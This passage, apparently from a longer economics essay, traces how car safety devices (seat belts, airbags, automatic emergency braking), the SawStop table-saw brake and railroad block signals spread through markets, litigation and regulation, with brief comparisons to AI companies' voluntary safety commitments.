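*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) traces this belief to Ford's 1956 models. Albaum, a former insurance executive, does not claim to be neutral. He sat for 18 years on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund and that campaigned for airbags.

Ford's 1956 cars had stronger door latches and a redesigned steering wheel, and buyers could add padded dashboards and lap belts. Ford built the year's advertising around these safety features. Chevrolet far outsold Ford early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched to other themes. Many in the industry concluded that "safety does not sell".

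The evidence for this was thin. Some Ford executives thought sales would have been even lower without the campaign, and we can't tell from one season's sales of two rival makes whether they were right. Demand for the optional belts, a more direct measure, far exceeded Ford's plans. But buyers who added a cheap belt to a Ford might not have switched from a Chevrolet to get one, and only switching would have put pressure on Ford's competitors.

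In 1961, in response to a New York law, the major carmakers announced that every 1962 model would have anchor points for front lap belts. They made the belts themselves standard from January 1964. They did this nationwide because mass-producing a separate version for one large state would have been awkward. State coupler laws had made railroad work more dangerous because cars with different couplers had to be joined, but seat belts did not pose this problem because they work the same regardless of what other cars have.

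The federal government then used its buying power. A 1964 law led to a list of 17 safety features for the 1967 cars that federal agencies bought. Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. When Congress considered a general safety bill that year, the carmakers offered to write voluntary standards instead. Their position weakened when General Motors (GM) admitted hiring private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a bestselling attack on car design. Both houses passed the bill unanimously.

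The 1966 act required the government to set safety performance standards for all new cars. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) soon took over this job. Its first group of standards included seat belts, but front lap belts had already been standard equipment for several years.

Cars had seat belts, but most people didn't wear them. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) reported that less than 20 percent of occupants were still using them in 1981. NHTSA had already found a way to raise belt use with an interlock, fitted to many 1974 models, that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In an IIHS survey, 44 percent of drivers in these cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8 percent in cars that had only a buzzer and a light.

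Drivers hated the interlock, which sometimes malfunctioned and left them stranded. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to forbid NHTSA to require it, and the ban became law that October. The interlock annoyed the same voters it protected, whereas the automatic coupler had protected brakemen at the railroads' expense.

### General Motors' airbags and the fight over a rule

An airbag works without any action by the occupant. When sensors detect a severe crash, gas fills a bag folded in the steering wheel or dashboard before the occupant hits either. Regulators called this a passive restraint. The other kind of passive restraint was the automatic seat belt, which moves into place when someone gets into the car.

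Federal regulators first proposed an airbag rule in 1969. In 1970 GM told them it would put airbags in all its cars by 1975. In 1973 it cut its planned production of cars with airbags for the 1974 and 1975 model years from 1 million to 150,000. It built about 10,000 over the 1974 to 1976 model years, then stopped. These figures come from *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, part of a 1982 background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

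GM blamed a lack of demand for airbags. It surveyed 475 people who had bought full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles, for which airbags were an option. Two-thirds were at least somewhat aware of the option, but only 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it. More than half thought airbags would be beneficial if every car had them. About a third were very interested at a price of $100, but only 1 percent were at $300.

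This is decent evidence that d was low in 1975, but GM had done little to raise it. GM officials later acknowledged that the company had failed to promote the airbag. It offered airbags only on large cars, whose sales collapsed during the oil crisis, and by its own account lost $250 on each airbag it sold. Buyers also had hardly any experience by which to judge airbags, because by May 1975 GM's had inflated in only 44 crashes.

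*Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt* describes how carmakers announced plans for airbags or automatic belts whenever the government proposed a rule, and cut those plans back whenever it delayed or weakened the rule. Much of the adoption that looked voluntary was preparation for a mandate, and the same may have been true of the Burlington brake trials.

The carmakers' best argument was that a lap and shoulder belt, when worn, protected people about as well as an airbag and cost much less. NHTSA replied that most people wouldn't wear one. In December 1974 it estimated that airbags with lap belts would save 11,600 lives a year once every car had them, while ordinary belts with a simple reminder would save 2,700. It put the benefits at 3.2 times the cost for airbags and 1.8 times for belts.

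In 1977 the government ordered passive restraints, either airbags or automatic belts, starting with 1982 models. Almost every carmaker planned to comply with automatic belts, mostly ones that people could detach. In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed the rule before it took effect. Raymond Peck, who ran NHTSA, reasoned that people would unhook these belts and be no safer than before.

State Farm, the largest car insurer, challenged the repeal, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that it was arbitrary. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, or belts that people could not detach. Peck thought airbags worked. While the case went on, he pressed carmakers to keep developing them and used federal contracts to help airbag suppliers survive.

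### The 1984 compromise

The decision then fell to Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation. Her department estimated how many more lives each policy would save every year than existing belts, which 12.5 percent of people wore. These are its midpoint figures:

| Policy | Extra lives saved a year |
|---|---|
| Automatic belts, 20 percent use | 750 |
| Belt-use laws in every state, 40 percent use | 3,220 |
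| Airbags alone | 6,190 |
| Automatic belts, 70 percent use | 6,270 |
| Belt-use laws in every state, 70 percent use | 6,720 |
| Airbags, with 12.5 percent also wearing lap and shoulder belts | 6,830 |

Nobody knew whether people would wear seat belts. A law requiring them to buckle up would be nearly as good as an airbag in every car, and far cheaper, if they complied, but automatic belts would be almost worthless if people were unwilling to wear them.

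Dole's rule of July 1984 required carmakers to put passive restraints in 10 percent of the cars they built from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988, and all cars from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed belt-use laws that met federal criteria. During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver with something other than an automatic belt counted as one and a half cars toward these percentages.

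Carmakers lobbied hard for state belt laws to escape the rule. Insurers and safety groups wanted both the laws and the rule, so they worked to make each law miss at least one of the criteria. New Jersey capped its fine at $20, below the $25 minimum in the criteria. California's law would have become void if the government had counted it towards the two-thirds.

States with qualifying belt laws never reached the threshold, so the rule took full effect. Meanwhile, belt use among drivers in 19 cities rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 46 percent in 1989, though some of the rise came from automatic belts. The country got both belt laws and automatic restraints, as critics of Dole's rule had wanted from the start. They probably couldn't have won the belt laws so quickly without the carmakers' lobbying.

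### How buyers came to want airbags

At first airbags sold no better than they had in the 1970s. Ford offered a driver's airbag on two ordinary models for about $815 and had sold 749 by February 1987. Its dealers disliked special orders. Only Mercedes, whose customers were rich, had no trouble selling them.

Ford also told NHTSA that it couldn't solve the remaining problems with passenger airbags by the deadline, and that it would have to use automatic belts if it had to protect both front seats automatically. It asked to keep selling cars with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt, and promised to build them in very large numbers. IIHS backed Ford, and in 1987 the government agreed to allow such cars until September 1993.

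In May 1988 Lee Iacocca, the head of Chrysler, announced that driver's airbags would be standard equipment. He had fought against airbags as president of Ford in the 1970s, and Chrysler's advertisements joked about teaching an old dog new tricks. Ford followed within a month. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. Chrysler based a television campaign on the crash.

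Chrysler, the smallest of the three big American carmakers, started the competition to equip cars with airbags. More than 500,000 new cars had driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million, or 27 percent, in 1990. By 1994, 91 percent of car models had them. GM was at a disadvantage that year because 44 percent of its car lines still lacked a passenger airbag, compared with 25 percent at Ford and Chrysler.

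Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, argue that the market for airbags worked efficiently. They find that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. They think this casts doubt on the value of car-safety regulation.

Carmakers eventually adopted airbags more widely than regulation required. The 1984 rule let them use automatic belts, and most did at first, but they switched to airbags when these proved popular. Airbags also spread in northern Europe in the early 1990s without any rule, and carmakers later added side airbags before anyone required them.

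But buyers learned from real crashes, so somebody first had to put airbags on the road. GM had tried and lost money, and no carmaker had much reason to pay for lessons that would also help its competitors. The mass-market airbags of the late 1980s came from companies that faced a deadline and earned extra credit for choosing airbags. According to Albaum, even the European demand grew out of the American experience. Mercedes was selling out of its optional airbags by mid-1984, so it might have spread the idea without any rule, but probably more slowly. The mandate therefore seems to have created the conditions in which d could rise, after which competition drove most of the adoption.

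Airbags were already spreading in December 1991, when Congress replaced the choice of passive restraints with a requirement for driver and front-passenger airbags. The carmakers accepted the goal but objected to a law that named the device. They also asked for a slower timetable, which Congress granted. The requirement covered all new cars from September 1997 and all light trucks a year later, though Albaum gives earlier dates for cars. By 1995, 90 percent of new cars already had both airbags. The law probably made more difference to light trucks, only 18 percent of which had a passenger airbag that year.

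### The people killed by early airbags

An airbag has to inflate before the occupant reaches it, so it opens with great force, and someone already close to it takes that force directly. By June 1998 NHTSA had counted 105 people killed by airbags in low-speed crashes. Forty were drivers, mostly women, and some were short and sat close to the wheel. Of the 65 passengers, 61 were infants or children. Most of the children were not wearing belts, and most of the infants were in rear-facing seats, which put their heads next to the dashboard.

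Airbags were still saving far more people than they killed. NHTSA estimated in March 1997 that they had saved 1,639 drivers and 189 passengers. But IIHS found in 1996 that passenger airbags raised deaths among children under ten in frontal crashes by 33 percent, even though they cut front-passenger deaths in those crashes by 18 percent overall.

Carmakers raised this danger in the 1970s, and IIHS answered with a survey in which fewer than 3 percent of 4,602 children were sitting where an opening airbag would hit them. In 1984 Dole's department admitted that it couldn't rule out injuries or deaths among children. Ford listed the problem in its 1986 petition, but two leading safety campaigners thought the company was exaggerating. Carmakers had raised so many objections over the years, several of which they later withdrew, that it must have been hard to tell which to take seriously.

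NHTSA warned parents about rear-facing seats in December 1991 but didn't change its crash test until March 1997. In the original test, a car hit a barrier at 30 mph with unbelted adult dummies in front, and an airbag had to open hard to stop them. The change allowed carmakers to use a gentler sled test instead, so they could reduce the bags' power by 20 to 35 percent. Most American models had weaker bags by the 1998 model year.

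NHTSA knew that weaker airbags might let more unbelted adults die, possibly enough to outweigh the children saved. Ricardo Martinez, the agency's head, told Albaum, "We were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children." He was also protecting the mandate, because NHTSA argued that a device that killed children in minor crashes could lose public support altogether.

Most of the trouble came from the test, which was a performance rule, rather than from the 1991 law, which named the airbag. The test covered only unbelted adults. Regulators had conceived it when few Americans wore seat belts, but about 61 percent did by 1996. In Australia, where more than 90 percent wore them, GM's subsidiary designed gentler airbags to work with belts, apparently with good results. Many European driver's airbags were 30 to 50 percent smaller than American ones. A performance rule can commit manufacturers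 to a dangerous design almost as firmly as a design rule if only one sort of design passes the test.

Naming the airbag in the statute also meant that neither carmakers nor NHTSA could drop it from the passenger side, even if the evidence had turned against it. In 1997, John Graham of the Harvard School of Public Health called the existing passenger airbag unacceptable. By his estimate, it cost nearly six times as much as a driver's airbag for the same gain in health, though the gap would mostly close if all children sat in the back. But in a 1996 poll, 65 percent of Americans wanted airbags on both sides in their next vehicle, so carmakers would probably have kept fitting them even if the law had let them stop.

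NHTSA could correct the test without going back to Congress, and did so within ten weeks of proposing the change. In 2000 it required advanced airbags, which carmakers had to test with dummies the size of small women and children.

Airbags also saved fewer lives than their supporters had expected. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that an airbag alone would prevent 40 percent of deaths. By 1993 IIHS put the reduction in driver deaths at 16 percent, and a year later NHTSA, using two methods, estimated 8 and 12 percent. More people wore belts by then, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent, but Graham thought the benefit was disappointing even for unbelted drivers.

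In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found no significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on collisions or injuries, and suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. Airbags could have no overall effect on injuries because they cause many minor ones. In State Farm's claims from serious collisions, drivers whose airbags had opened were somewhat more likely to be hurt at all, but 35 percent less likely to have a moderate or severe injury. The evidence on deaths is harder to reconcile with their explanation. One IIHS comparison of driver deaths in cars with airbags to death rates in earlier versions of the same models showed a 16 percent reduction, which should already account for any deaths from faster driving.

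### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect a likely collision, warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. Unlike a belt or an airbag, it also protects people outside the car, such as pedestrians and anyone in the vehicle ahead, though buyers may not pay for that protection.

Insurers pay for some of this external harm. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports on a study of Mazdas by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, which found that automatic braking and related features reduced insurance claims, and that the benefits grew as Mazda combined and updated the features. The claims covered harm to other people as well as damage to the insured car. But the savings go first to insurers and their customers, and the carmaker gains only if those savings make buyers willing to pay more.

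In March 2016, 20 carmakers that together sold nearly all new cars in the United States pledged to make automatic braking standard on almost all their lighter vehicles by September 2022. Like AI companies' voluntary commitments, the pledge carried no special legal penalty, but it set a deadline and a standard, and the public could follow each company's progress.

CarPro's *Almost All New Vehicles Have Automatic Emergency Braking* reports that all 20 carmakers kept their pledge to install the technology. Fifteen had done so before the final year. The last five, including GM, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche, fitted it to more than 95 percent of the vehicles they produced in the year from September 2022.

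The standard they had agreed to was low. A car could pass by slowing by 10 mph before hitting a stationary target in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both tests. A car that slowed from 25 to 15 mph would therefore pass, yet still hit the target with more than a third of its original energy. The pledge included no tests at highway speed, in the dark or with pedestrians, who are the people least able to influence which car somebody buys.

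Carmakers did more than they had promised. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, reports that both ordinary and pedestrian automatic braking were on 91 to 94 percent of vehicles by the 2023 model year. In its 2021 report, no driver-assistance feature had been on more than 75 percent. Once a car has the cameras and brakes for one kind of automatic braking, adding the other costs relatively little.

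Safety ratings probably helped too. They raise d by showing buyers a difference between cars that they couldn't judge for themselves, and they can become stricter without a new law or pledge. In April 2024 IIHS introduced a harder braking test with higher speeds and targets such as motorcycles. Fewer than a third of the SUVs in the first round did well. Less than a year later, according to Automotive Dive, 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. The two groups of vehicles were not the same, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks, but no regulation required it.

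### The federal braking rule

In 2021 Congress ordered the government to set a minimum standard for automatic braking, and NHTSA issued its rule in 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, set out what it requires of nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029:

- They must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph.
- They must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.
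- They must brake automatically at up to 90 mph for an imminent crash with another vehicle, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

The rule requires a car travelling at 62 mph to avoid touching the vehicle ahead. At that speed, a car has about six times as much energy as at 25 mph, the highest speed in the pledge's tests. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The rule sets a performance standard and lets carmakers choose the sensors.

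Toyota, Volkswagen, a small sports-car maker and the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The agency granted some of the requests in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged.

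The trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then sued. In its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it praised the technology as "game-changing" and pointed to the voluntary pledge. The group objected mainly to the no-contact test at 62 mph, which its chief executive had called "practically impossible", according to Noble's *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*. It also said that the rule would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers. Consumer Reports called the suit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

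The court put the case on hold in February 2025 so that the Trump administration could review the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. On November 24, 2026, the administration proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The main reason, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in preliminary tests. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The agency has also asked for comments on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars would brake for no reason.

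The test results give the carmakers' complaint some support, but they don't show that the standard is impossible to meet, since the 2025 models came out four years before the deadline and didn't have to be designed to meet it. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group pointed out that the same department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

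The pledge put a weak version of the device in nearly every new car within about seven years. The rule will have taken eight to ten years from the act of Congress to its deadline, but it requires much more. NHTSA is often slow to finish rules. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 the agency had finished six, all late. The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

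### How long a device takes to reach every car

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Carmakers introduced it voluntarily in the 1990s, and a 2007 rule required it in all new light vehicles from September 2011. According to Automotive Fleet, the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that it took 16 years to become available in a quarter of all cars on the road, and expected it to take 20 years to reach half and 34 to reach 95 percent.

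Side airbags took 10, 15 and 31 years to reach the same levels. No rule explicitly requires them, but a tougher federal side-impact test has made them hard to leave out. Stability control was expected to take 14 years to go from half of cars to 95 percent, and side airbags 16. The direct mandate for stability control therefore made at most a small difference at that stage.

The reason is that car-safety rules usually apply only to new vehicles. The institute also estimates, according to Automotive Fleet, that 95 percent of registered vehicles will have rear cameras in 2039 and automatic braking in 2045. A federal rule required cameras in all new light vehicles from May 2018, and the pledge had put automatic braking in nearly all of them by 2023. In both cases, the technology takes a little over two decades to spread from nearly all new vehicles to 95 percent of registered ones. The 1893 railroad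 act worked much faster because it covered railroad cars already in service, and nearly all of them had automatic couplers within ten years.

A mandate for new cars can therefore change when a safety technology starts to spread, but does little to make it spread faster. If NHTSA's estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, the proposed two-year delay would eventually lead to roughly 720 more deaths, spread over the years that cars sold during the delay are on the road. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their automatic braking early to earn better ratings, or if systems rushed out for 2029 would have caused crashes by braking for no reason.

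## Table saws that stop on contact with skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. Since 2004, Americans have been able to buy a saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. The technology works well, but unlike airbags, it never became common, and no law requires it.

Hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 Americans a year for table saw blade injuries between 2010 and 2021, according to *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that regulates household products. The proposed rule estimates 49,176 injuries in 2017, including those treated at doctors' offices and clinics. About 4,500 of these were amputations. Bench saws, the small portable type, make up about four-fifths of sales, and about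 one in 180 of them injures somebody each year.

### How the saw stops

The saw keeps a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but a human body can store enough electric charge to change it as soon as skin touches the blade. The saw then releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The block stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

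In CPSC's tests, the blade cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into a rubber probe moving towards it at 1 metre per second. At that speed the probe travels a millimetre every millisecond, so the saw must have reacted in less than three milliseconds. Cuts this shallow usually heal without surgery. SawStop, which makes these saws, gave CPSC data on more than 7,000 activations, none of which caused a severe injury.

Each activation uses up a $95 brake cartridge and usually ruins the blade, which costs $30 to $90. Judging by SawStop's cartridge sales, this happens about once every nine years of use, so the average cost is $14 to $21 a year. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, estimated this cost at $36 a year. Wet wood and aluminium can also trigger the brake, so users can switch off the detection until they next restart the saw.

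### The attempt to license the device

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the system in 1999 and founded SawStop the next year to license it to the big manufacturers. He showed them a prototype in August 2000 and asked for a royalty of about 8 percent of each saw's wholesale price. The fullest account of what followed is in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit in a suit SawStop later brought. At that stage of the case, the court had to treat SawStop's allegations as true.

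The manufacturers were impressed at first. Ryobi's lawyer wanted to adopt the device as fast as possible, and by January 2002 the company had agreed to a draft licence with a royalty that started at 3 percent and could rise to between 5 and 8 percent. SawStop asked Ryobi to correct a small ambiguity in the draft, and Ryobi stopped replying. Black & Decker offered a 1 percent royalty if SawStop accepted liability for various risks. By June 2002 every negotiation had failed.

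The manufacturers had some ordinary reasons for caution. The device was untested in the market, and SawStop thought fitting it to every saw might take until 2008. The device did not prevent kickback, in which the blade throws the wood back at the user. One industry insider worried that people who relied on it would stop using other safety equipment. SawStop responded by making its own saws, which it began selling in 2004.

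### Why no manufacturer wanted to be first

The manufacturers also worried about lawsuits. Someone suing over a dangerous design usually has to show that a safer one was feasible, most easily by pointing to a competitor who sells it. In February 2001 a Black & Decker representative spoke to defence lawyers about keeping evidence of SawStop out of court. According to the Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), SawStop's vice president, David Fanning, who was in the audience, took the message to be that if no manufacturer adopted the device, they could all argue that it wasn't viable.

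Suppose there are five large manufacturers, and fitting the device would cost each of them 6 a year more than it brings in from buyers. While none of them fits the device, courts accept that it is unproven, and lawsuits cost each company 1 a year. Once one company fits it, lawsuits cost any company without it 10 a year.

The first manufacturer to fit the device raises its loss from 1 to 6. The other four then fit it too, because they would otherwise lose 10, and all five end up 5 worse off than before. As with the tanker firms' hose fitting, the market is stable if all firms adopt or none do, but the saw makers are better off if none do.

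L in the adoption condition is usually an incentive for a firm to fit a safety device. For table saws, L is close to zero until a large competitor adopts the device, so it gives no firm a reason to go first. Courts could avoid this problem by comparing a device's cost with the harm it prevents, even if nobody sells it yet.

The manufacturers in this example don't need to conspire, since each has its own reason to refuse the technology. An agreement would matter only if one of them expected to gain by adopting it first, perhaps by winning enough customers from the others.

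### The Osorio verdict and the antitrust suit

In 2010 a federal jury in Boston awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that didn't stop on contact with skin. The defence argued that SawStop's technology wasn't viable, but an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. A jury could evidently find a saw defective for lacking a device that no large manufacturer used, so manufacturers could no longer rely on their shared refusal to adopt it as a defence.

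But the verdict did not bind other juries, and one award was small compared with the cost of changing every saw. CPSC's lowest estimate of the extra manufacturing cost is $193 per bench saw, or about $81 million a year for the 419,000 saws it expected companies to sell annually under a rule. The industry would have had to lose 54 cases like Osorio's every year to pay that much in damages. That is about one win for every fifty of the roughly 2,700 bench-saw amputations each year, so liability could have forced the change only if victims won regularly.

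David Peot, a former Ryobi engineer, testified at the Osorio trial about an October 2001 meeting of manufacturers. SawStop said the testimony was the evidence of collusion it had been looking for, and in 2014 it sued nearly two dozen companies under antitrust law. It alleged that the companies had agreed at the meeting that either all of them or none of them would adopt the device, and had then decided against adopting it. It also accused them of corrupting the industry's safety standards.

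A district court dismissed the suit. In 2015 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claims about standards, because it saw only ordinary participation in a lawful process, but it revived the boycott claim against some of the companies. The manufacturers had argued that if they feared lawsuits, they would have rushed to buy licences once SawStop started selling saws. The majority replied that SawStop was so small that the manufacturers could still call its device a fringe technology. Judge Wilkinson dissented. He thought the companies had more likely decided separately that the device was unproven or too expensive, since some of them kept negotiating after the meeting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the manufacturers' appeal in 2016.

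SawStop lost its antitrust suit in 2018 because it had sued too late, and no court ever decided whether there had been a boycott. Antitrust claims expire after four years, and the Fourth Circuit held that SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 at the latest. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that saw makers were colluding to suppress his invention.

The evidence of a boycott is mixed. At the 2001 meeting, the manufacturers voted to pool their test data and develop their own finger-sensing technology, which they announced in 2003. This was less blatant than the boycott SawStop alleged, but a joint project would also have given each company an excuse not to buy a licence in the meantime. One manufacturer, S-B Power Tool, had ended its talks with SawStop a month before the meeting. SawStop sought $200 million in damages before trebling, according to Reinhart, a law firm that defended the manufacturers.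 A claim that large is enough to make any group of competitors, including AI companies, careful about how they cooperate on safety.

### What buyers chose without a rule

According to SawStop's own brief in the 2015 appeal, its saws made up less than 1 percent of all table saws sold in the United States. This is only weak evidence that buyers would pay little for safety, and so that d was small, because buyers were choosing between whole saws. In 2023 the cheapest SawStop cost $900, while the cheapest bench saw cost $129. Most of that difference came from things other than the brake, whose parts added only about $58 to the cost of a saw in 2012. No company sold a basic bench saw with the device, so nobody knows how many people would have paid about $200 more for one.

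The low demand is still surprising, because the person at risk is often the buyer. CPSC estimates that the device would prevent $3,153 worth of harm over a bench saw's ten-year life. Buyers may underestimate the danger, or expect health insurance to cover much of the cost. The estimate may also overstate the benefit to many of them. Pain and suffering, which the agency values from jury awards, makes up 69 percent of the total cost of injuries. If the same share applies to bench saws, the device would save about $980 in medical costs and lost work. The $3,153 is also an average, and someone who cuts a few boards a year would gain much less than a carpenter.

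Many woodworkers who wrote to the CPSC, including some who owned a SawStop, wanted buyers to be free to choose whether to buy the safety feature. Their argument is stronger for table saws than for the crash valve, where the owner's choice endangers the neighbours, but it is weaker when an employee or a family member uses the saw.

### The proposed federal rule

Gass and his colleagues petitioned CPSC in April 2003 to require such a device. The agency began a rulemaking in 2011, published a proposal in 2017 and revised it in November 2023. Manufacturers could also have adopted a requirement through UL, a private body that writes safety standards for tools, but proposals there failed in 2015 and 2016.

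CPSC proposed a performance rule. A saw could cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe moving at 1 metre per second. UL had identified 4 mm as roughly the depth at which a cut to a finger becomes a serious injury, and the agency subtracted half a millimetre for the outer skin. Its estimates per saw, in 2021 dollars, were:

| Type of saw | Harm prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,153 | $338–1,210 |
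| Contractor | $5,175 | $531–1,376 |
| Cabinet | $11,579 | $576–1,276 |

Contractor and cabinet saws are larger and last longer. The costs include replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw. The agency estimated a total net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, assuming that the device prevents all the harm from blade injuries. At the 90 percent effectiveness that the agency assumed elsewhere, and that the table uses, the total is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

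CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. Some people would keep an old table saw or use a handheld circular saw instead, and their injuries would reduce the benefit.

#### The case for cheaper guards

The manufacturers argued that better blade guards had already solved much of the problem. Users often removed the old guards because they blocked the view or got in the way of certain cuts. Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has required a modular guard, which comes in separate pieces, and a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that helps prevent kickback. CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017 supported the manufacturers, finding that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws with the old guards.

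But injuries did not clearly fall as the new guards spread. The study's figures imply that by 2017, about 56 percent of saws in use with a known guard type had the new guards. If these saws were seven times safer, the overall injury rate should have fallen by almost half. Instead it went from 34.7 emergency-department injuries per 10,000 saws in 2010 to 38.1 in 2017. People would have had to use each saw about twice as much to offset such an improvement. A more likely explanation is that buyers of the newer saws were more careful, a possibility the agency itself raised.

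The economic case for the rule depends heavily on how well the new guards work. If they were as good as the study suggested, the brake would prevent only about $850 of harm on a new bench saw, which is within the range of the brake's estimated cost. CPSC conceded that the rule's benefits might not exceed its costs in that case.

#### The patent objection

The proposed rule let manufacturers choose any technology, but in practice SawStop controlled most of the options. SawStop had wanted large manufacturers to offer this kind of protection, but in 2015 it accused Bosch of infringing its patents with the REAXX, a saw that used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. The REAXX had limited cuts to 2.5 mm or less in CPSC's tests, and its $100 cartridge worked twice without ruining the blade. In January 2017 the U.S. International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing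 it.

Gass first asked for a royalty of 8 percent, or $24 on a saw with a wholesale price of $300, which was much less than the cost of building in the device. The bigger difficulty was that once a law made the device compulsory, SawStop could charge far more or refuse to license its competitors at all, and CPSC had no power to make it grant licences or to limit its prices.

The agency hoped competing designs would appear. It proposed giving manufacturers three years to comply instead of the usual maximum of 180 days, and noted that two of SawStop's patents had expired. Felder was the only other company selling such a system in the United States, on a saw that cost more than $25,000.

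In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up an important patent, number 9,724,840, if the rule took effect. The manufacturer of Janney's railroad coupler had made a similar concession before Congress acted. SawStop's offer came more than twenty years after its petition and did not cover its many other patents.

#### The withdrawal

CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, objected in CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* to regulations that raise costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition without reasonably advancing safety. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, also recommended dropping the proposed standard, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

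CPSC's formal withdrawal of the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on September 29, 2025, more than 22 years after the petition. CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to revive the rule. It seems unlikely to do so soon, since CPSC (2026) was still cutting existing regulations in September 2026.

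## Railroad safety without device rules, and two costly rules

Block signals spread on American railroads without a law requiring them, unlike the table-saw brake, which stayed rare. By McChord's figures, railroads had block signals on 48,743 miles of line in 1906 and 76,410 in 1911, a rise of 57 percent. A bill to require them had come before every session of Congress since the winter of 1905, but it never passed.

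### Why railroads bought block signals

On lines without block signals, dispatchers controlled trains by telegraph. An operator at a station copied the dispatcher's order and handed it to the crew, who had to remember where to wait for a train coming the other way. A mistake by any of them could put two trains on the same stretch of track. Federal inspectors investigated 47 collisions between 1911 and 1913 and traced 23 to such mistakes.

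A block system divides the line into sections and normally allows only one train in each section at a time. A signal at the entrance shows the engineer whether the section is clear. Signalmen set the signal by hand, or the train sets it automatically when its wheels connect the two rails electrically.

Collisions and derailments destroyed $50 million of property between 1907 and 1911, so a railroad that prevented some of them saved its own locomotives and cars. On busy lines, signals also let trains follow one another more closely. In the adoption condition, s was therefore large. A railroad could install signals without waiting for its neighbours to do so, because any company's crew could read a signal beside the track.

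The railroads faced some government pressure. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had recommended a law in 1903, and a company that expected one had reason to start early. Even so, in 1911 less than a third of the country's roughly 240,000 miles of railroad had block signals, and some lines still had none almost a century later. On one of these lines, at Graniteville, South Carolina, a freight train ran through a wrongly set switch in 2005 and hit a parked train. Chlorine from its tank cars killed nine people, and 5,400 had to leave their homes for nearly two weeks, according to Roskind (2009), in *Positive Train Control Systems*.

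### The price of a worker's death

In 1908 Congress made it easier for railroad workers in interstate commerce to sue their employers by sharply limiting the companies' defences. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death, which had cost a railroad perhaps $200, now cost it $2,000. Large railroads set up safety departments and committees of managers and workers, and death rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910.

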